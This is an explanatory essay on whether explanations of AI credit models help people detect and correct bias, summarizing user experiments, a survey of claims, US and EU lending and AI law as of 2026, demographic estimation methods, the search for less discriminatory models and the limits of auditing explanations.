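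The explanations in the previous experiment named race. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model uses a proxy for gender. They took records from Prosper, a small-loan website, and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that women repaid on time less often than men. In a second version of the data, they replaced gender with the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. They trained models on both versions.

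The 350 participants, all in the United States, each saw either the applicants' gender or their university. They judged ten applicants with the help of the model's predictions, then rated how fair the system was across genders on a scale from 1 to 5. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

When the chart included gender, the fairness rating was 0.89 points lower than without a chart. When it included university instead, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The university chart listed the women's colleges and their negative weights, but participants had to connect them to gender themselves.

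The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told roughly half of the participants in the university version which colleges were linked to women. In this group, people who had the charts lowered their fairness rating by 0.66 points. The charts had not changed, so what people detected depended on knowing about the proxy.

### Noticing bias and following it anyway

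Goyal and colleagues also examined the participants' decisions. Each set of ten applicants had five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so the women's approval rate was 0.67 times the men's. The table shows how explanations and disclosures changed participants' fairness ratings and the same ratio in their own decisions. A higher ratio here means more equal decisions, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. For university, the disclosure rows cover people who learned about both the bias and the colleges.

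| Comparison | Gender: rating | Gender: ratio | University: rating | University: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations or none | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Before and after disclosure, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Before and after disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Both or neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

The first row shows that explanations made decisions less equal in both versions. Participants with explanations approved 13 percentage points fewer women in the gender version and 7 points fewer in the university version. In the gender version, they were better at recognizing that the model was unfair but followed its bias more closely.

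Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalize a biased prediction, and the participants' comments support this. People judged colleges by their own ideas of prestige when they had no explanations, but some adopted the model's view when they had them. One of these participants wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after the disclosure, one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

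When people had explanations of the university model, disclosure made their decisions more equal, but this mostly reversed the harm from the explanations. People who had both explanations and disclosure were better at recognizing the bias than people who had neither (last row), but their decisions were not significantly more equal.

The effect of disclosure is also less certain than that of explanations. All participants received some disclosure before reviewing the second set of applicants, so there was no comparison group to measure how much decisions would have changed with practice alone. The disclosure also stated that decision makers should follow the four-fifths rule, and some participants may simply have followed that instruction.

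Explanations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. But women repaid less often in the data the researchers had constructed, so participants could raise their accuracy by copying the model's bias. A lender that measured only accuracy would have missed this and concluded that the explanations worked.

In all conditions, participants' decisions were more equal than the model's, but explanations led them to correct less of its bias. Goyal and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they no longer had the model's predictions.

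### Overriding more often without overriding better

A loan officer can correct a model only by overriding some of its recommendations, ideally just the wrong ones. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested whether explanations help people do this. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer.

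All participants received the same 14 recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones followed gender stereotypes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw no explanation. The second group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and the third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models that made the same predictions for all 14 biographies.

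| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

Explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, which stayed close to the 57% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. But participants considered the model fairer when the explanations showed job-related words, even though its recommendations were the same and their own decisions had a wider gender gap. A company could therefore choose a model whose explanations look relevant to the job, which would make a biased system seem fairer while making its users' decisions less fair.

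Gendered words halved the gap because they made participants suspicious. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job-related words. The first group labeled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not the labels were correct.

The same can happen at the lender. Suppose its model refuses 40 women, half of whom would repay. An officer who suspects bias approves ten of them at random, of whom, on average, five repay and five default. Another officer recognizes the model's mistakes and approves ten who repay. Both raise women's approval rate by the same amount, but the first officer makes as many mistakes as the model did and loses the lender $2,500, while the second makes ten fewer and earns it $5,000.

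In all three groups of the experiment, participants overrode wrong recommendations more often than right ones, but neither kind of explanatory highlighting improved that ratio. Participants' suspicion narrowed the gender gap because all the model's mistakes followed stereotypes. If a model made the opposite mistakes, the same suspicion could widen the gap.

People who considered the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who considered it fairest, but they were no better at choosing which ones to override. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many people judge a model by whether it uses sensitive information, although a model can discriminate without using any, as the postcode examples showed. The researchers cite a study in which participants changed their views on using such information after learning that removing it can harm marginalized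 groups.

Studies of other tasks have also found that explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system together perform better than either does alone. When accuracy does improve, people may just be following a good model more often, and the same habit would lead them to follow a biased one.

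All these experiments used short text or charts to explain simple predictions. A trained loan officer with more time might do better, and so might someone who could question the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's first level of evaluation would test this directly.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Researchers make much broader claims than these experiments support. Deck and colleagues surveyed articles published from 2016 onward, identified seven kinds of claim, and raised objections to each.

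| Claim: explanations… | One of the objections |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | People can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
| Help people report on formal fairness criteria | Developers can manipulate explanations to hide the use of a protected attribute |
| Help people find the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on assumptions about what counts as unfair |
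| Help people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can harm a group that needs its own pattern |
| Inform people's judgments of fairness | Companies have an incentive to choose the least revealing explanation |
| Improve perceptions of fairness | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | People may follow or override the model at the wrong times |

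The experiments bear most directly on the last three claims. In its objection to the seventh claim, the survey warns about laws that rely on human oversight. If the overseer has no effective way to recognize a bad recommendation, human approval may only make the model's decisions look legitimate.

Deck and colleagues make three main criticisms of the literature. The first is vagueness, as when an article says that explanations "guarantee" fairness without naming a fairness criterion. Second, many claims lack a moral argument. They do not explain, for example, why a model should never use a protected attribute or why it is good for people to see a system as fair. Third, many claims overstate what the methods can do. LIME and SHAP, for instance, can indicate that a model uses gender, but a loan officer cannot tell from this which refusals are mistaken.

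Some of the evidence for the third criticism comes from the occupation experiment, whose three authors also wrote the survey with Deck. Goyal and colleagues provide independent support, having found similar problems using a different task and different participants.

The survey recommends that anyone who claims explanations promote fairness specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method promotes it and who benefits. For example, the lender might make the testable claim that Shapley values help its compliance staff find the inputs that contribute most to the gap in approval rates, rather than just saying that explanations make its lending fair.

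## What the law requires and what an auditor can conclude

The law requires a lender not to discriminate and, separately, to give reasons to the people it refuses. A lender can meet one duty without meeting the other. For example, if it refused everyone in group B and gave group membership as the reason, its explanations would be accurate but its decisions would still be illegal.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

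The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers both duties in American lending. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refused applicant can then obtain the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet internal standards.

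According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must come from factors the lender scored, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

The commentary also allows several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These choices can produce different reasons for the same refusal:

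| | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Payment history | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 12 |

This applicant falls furthest behind on income when compared with people who barely passed, and on payment history when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, and the lender may give either as the main one.

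### True reasons that leave a gap invisible

Suppose a lender requires five years at the same address and no recent missed payments. It receives 100 applications from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 30 |
| Refused, length of residence | 20 | 60 |
| Refused, missed payments | 10 | 10 |

The lender sends 100 refusal letters, and every reason in them is true. But none of the letters shows that the lender approved 70% of group A and only 30% of group B. Even if all the refused applicants compared their letters, they would learn only that 70 of them belonged to group B. To calculate the approval rates, they would also need to know how many people from each group applied.

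The reasons become more useful when someone counts them by group. Length of residence led to 40 more refusals in group B than in group A, which accounts for the whole gap in approvals. An auditor could then ask whether length of residence predicts repayment, and whether requiring two years would work as well as requiring five.

### Indirect discrimination claims in American lending

Until 2026, the commentary to Regulation B described an "effects test" for American lenders, under which a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no practice with a less disparate impact could reasonably meet that need as well.

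In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate, as far as possible, liability for disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B, for which it is responsible. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) instead states that the Act does not provide for such a test. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

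Neutral criteria can still be illegal if a lender intentionally designs or applies them as proxies to favor or disadvantage a protected group. On the CFPB's reading, the five-year residence requirement would violate the Act if the lender chose it to keep group B out, but not if it merely had that effect.

The CFPB's argument is based on the wording of the credit statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court reasoned that this phrase refers to an action's consequences. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and has no similar phrase.

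Opponents reply that the court also accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the housing law that lacks the phrase. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if such claims did not exist, and that the credit statute has no such exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB gives the report less weight than the statute's text.

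Consumer groups argued that claims based on effects matter particularly for automated models, because intent is hard to prove. The CFPB responded that liability based on effects could burden AI developers and hinder the use of models that expand access to credit.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims in credit cases. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that accepted such claims and two that assumed, without deciding, that they were possible. It acknowledges that courts have final authority on the question.

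The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second lawsuit against the rule.

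The rule does not change other laws. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, employers can face them under federal employment law, and some states have their own rules. However, the 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law still prohibits indirect discrimination, but a lender's duty to explain its decisions comes from separate laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

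The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

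The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

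The postponement's effect on Article 86 is unclear. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1. In December 2026, a lender could therefore argue that its system does not yet legally count as high-risk. Borrowers may have a firmer claim under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026. It lets consumers ask for human intervention and an explanation when a credit check involves automated processing.

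Explanation methods can help companies comply with the AI Act but cannot meet all its requirements. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed the Act's implications for a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. They concluded that compliance also needs risk management, technical standards and legal assessment. The Act mainly regulates the organizations that develop or use a system, and gives less attention to the needs of the doctors who read the system's explanations.

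None of these rights entitles a refused applicant to see approval rates by group. The lender or an auditor needs demographic data to calculate those rates.

### Permission to use demographic data

American lenders often lack this data because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions include lenders testing their own compliance and mortgage lenders, who have to collect some of this information. In the EU, data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Those restrictions don't cover sex or age, so a European lender can more easily measure a gap between men and women than one between ethnic groups.

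The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* permits some uses of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This permission now extends beyond developers of high-risk systems to organizations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that harmful bias can also come from how an organization uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk category. One example is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

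The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the strict one, as Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The organization must also meet these conditions, among others:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough for the task.
- The organization protects the data and strictly controls access.
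- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect applicants' privacy but make some checks harder. A lender that deletes the data after correcting a gap may be unable to tell whether the gap has returned. The ban on access by other parties also appears to prevent the lender from sharing the data with an outside auditor, who would then have to rely on the lender's figures. The new permission for other AI systems does not require anyone to look for bias.

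### When group membership is an estimate

Lenders and regulators that lack demographic data often estimate people's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. A common method uses this formula:

P(B | surname, area) ∝ P(B | surname) × P(area | B)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and the rest belong to group A. The applicant's area is home to 3% of everyone in group B and 1% of everyone in group A. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group B and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group A. The applicant's chance of belonging to group B is therefore 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.006), or two-thirds. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

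Estimates like this can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. In the earlier example, two postcodes have 100 applicants each, and group A makes up 90% of the north and 10% of the south. An auditor who knows only the postcodes could assign everyone in the north to group A and everyone in the south to group B. They could also count each northern applicant as 0.9 of a person in group A and 0.1 in group B, with the reverse in the south.

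| Lender's decisions | True gap | Everyone assigned to likelier group | Fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all of the north and none of the south | 80 points | 100 points | 80 points |
| Approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B in each postcode | 20 points | 16 points | 12.8 points |

Fractions give the right answer when decisions depend only on postcode. When the lender favors group A within each postcode, both methods underestimate the gap, and fractions underestimate it more. An auditor therefore needs some evidence of how the lender makes decisions to know which way the estimate is likely to be wrong.

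The legal position of such estimates is also unclear. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use the estimates to check compliance with the Act, but the CFPB declined, partly because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. In the EU, the restrictions on sensitive data may apply to estimates of someone's ethnicity, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the restrictions can cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic.

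### The search for a less discriminatory model

Once a lender has measured a gap, it can look for another model that serves its business about as well with a smaller gap. This was part of the old effects test in American credit law, and it remains relevant wherever a lender has to justify indirect discrimination. The search has four steps:

1. Decide how much accuracy the lender can give up.
2. Train many models with different inputs, settings, random starting points and fairness constraints.
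3. Discard those that are not accurate enough.
4. Choose the model with the smallest gap and test it on new applicants.

The result depends heavily on the first step. Suppose the search produces these models:

| | Error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 18.0% | 20 points |
| Different random start | 18.1% | 18 points |
| No postcode | 18.3% | 14 points |
| Fairness constraint | 19.5% | 4 points |

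A lender that accepts half a percentage point of extra error would choose the model without postcode, while one that accepts two points would choose the model with the fairness constraint. Deciding how much extra error to accept is a value judgment, like choosing the weight of a fairness penalty.

The final test needs new applicants because a model's measured gap may be small by chance. With 1,000 applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 2.2 percentage points. A lender that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap will tend to pick one whose gap was small by chance. Failing to find a better model is also weak evidence that none exists, since the lender can try only some of the possible models.

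The lender needs group data to compare the models, but the chosen model can score applicants without it. This makes the search less legally risky than setting separate thresholds for each group, which treats applicants differently because of their group. Some risk remains in the United States, where the CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race and so raises constitutional concerns. Opponents of its rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of this, and that approving one borrower does not take a loan away from another.

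American lenders have also lost a more direct way to close gaps. Special purpose credit programs let lenders offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs if a for-profit organization offers or takes part in them.

### What outcomes tell an outside auditor

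An auditor can measure a gap in outcomes without understanding the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that monitoring outcomes can reveal many small disparities in loan decisions that people reading explanations might miss.

Suppose a large lender decides on 50,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 50% of group A and 48% of group B. It therefore refuses 1,000 more people in group B than in group A. Chance would typically move the gap by only about 0.3 points, so the auditor can be confident the two-point gap is real. Someone reading the refusal letters one by one would see only ordinary reasons such as debt and income.

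Outcome monitoring cannot show why the gap exists, and the auditor usually has to decide in advance which groups to compare. Explanations can help with both problems, because they may point to a cause or to a flaw that nobody was looking for. But Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that people tend to see what they expect to see in an explanation. As an example, they cite a finding that many methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced similar highlights for a trained network and for one that made random predictions.

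A gap between groups does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Under European law, a lender may be able to justify it. In the United States, lenders asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish intentional discrimination, but the agency left that question to the courts.

### Checking explanations from outside

An auditor who uses a lender's explanations also has to check them, because a company can deliberately make explanations misleading. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations an auditor would need to check them.

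Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a simple rule that applies to a limited set of similar people. For example, a lender might write to an applicant that, among people with a similar income and job history, it approves those with less than $10,000 of debt. If applicants pool their letters, an auditor can check whether this rule correctly predicts the decisions for the other applicants it covers. They proved that the number of letters required can become impractically large when each explanation covers few people.

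When a model has many inputs, an explanation can easily cover nobody but the applicant. Suppose an explanation covers people who are close to the applicant on every input, and a tenth of all applicants are close enough on any one input. If the inputs are unrelated, an explanation covers one person in 100 with two inputs and one in a million with six. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, about 99% of the six-input explanations would cover nobody else, and the auditor would have no way to tell whether the lender had made those explanations up.

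The difficulty arises when the auditor has only the decisions and explanations that real applicants received. An auditor who can submit invented applications could test an applicant's explanation directly by submitting many applications similar to that applicant's. If the model is readable, the auditor could check the calculation itself.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the survey of more than 300 publications, makes a broader claim. It argues that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, which requires a model to judge people by the same criteria whatever their group. In its example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group, and both are successful. But the model penalizes debt more heavily in one group and rewards income more in the other. With the lender's threshold of two thirds, the scores might be:

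| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Income | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Debt | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The two decisions are the same, but the different criteria could lead to different decisions for other applicants. If the debt were twice as large and its effect also doubled, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.61, and only the applicant from group A would get the loan.

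The survey argues that procedural fairness depends on what would happen if a person's group changed, which nobody can learn from records of actual decisions without causal assumptions. Suppose everyone in the north belongs to group A and everyone in the south belongs to group B. One lender subtracts 0.1 from the scores of people in the south, and another subtracts 0.1 from the scores of people in group B. Every real applicant would get the same score from both lenders, so an auditor could not tell from the scores which lender penalizes group membership directly.

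This argument is strong against certifying a model from its past decisions, but weaker when the auditor can submit altered applications. An application from a member of group B with a northern address would get a lower score from the second lender than from the first. If two models give the same score to every possible application, no outside test can distinguish them, but each applicant would also get the same treatment from both.

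Even with this access, an auditor can prove a difference more easily than rule one out. If a model always gives the same answer to the same application, a single pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's group but get different decisions shows that group membership can change the decision. If the auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen pairs and finds no changed decisions, they can be 95% confident only that group membership changes fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on applications like those tested.
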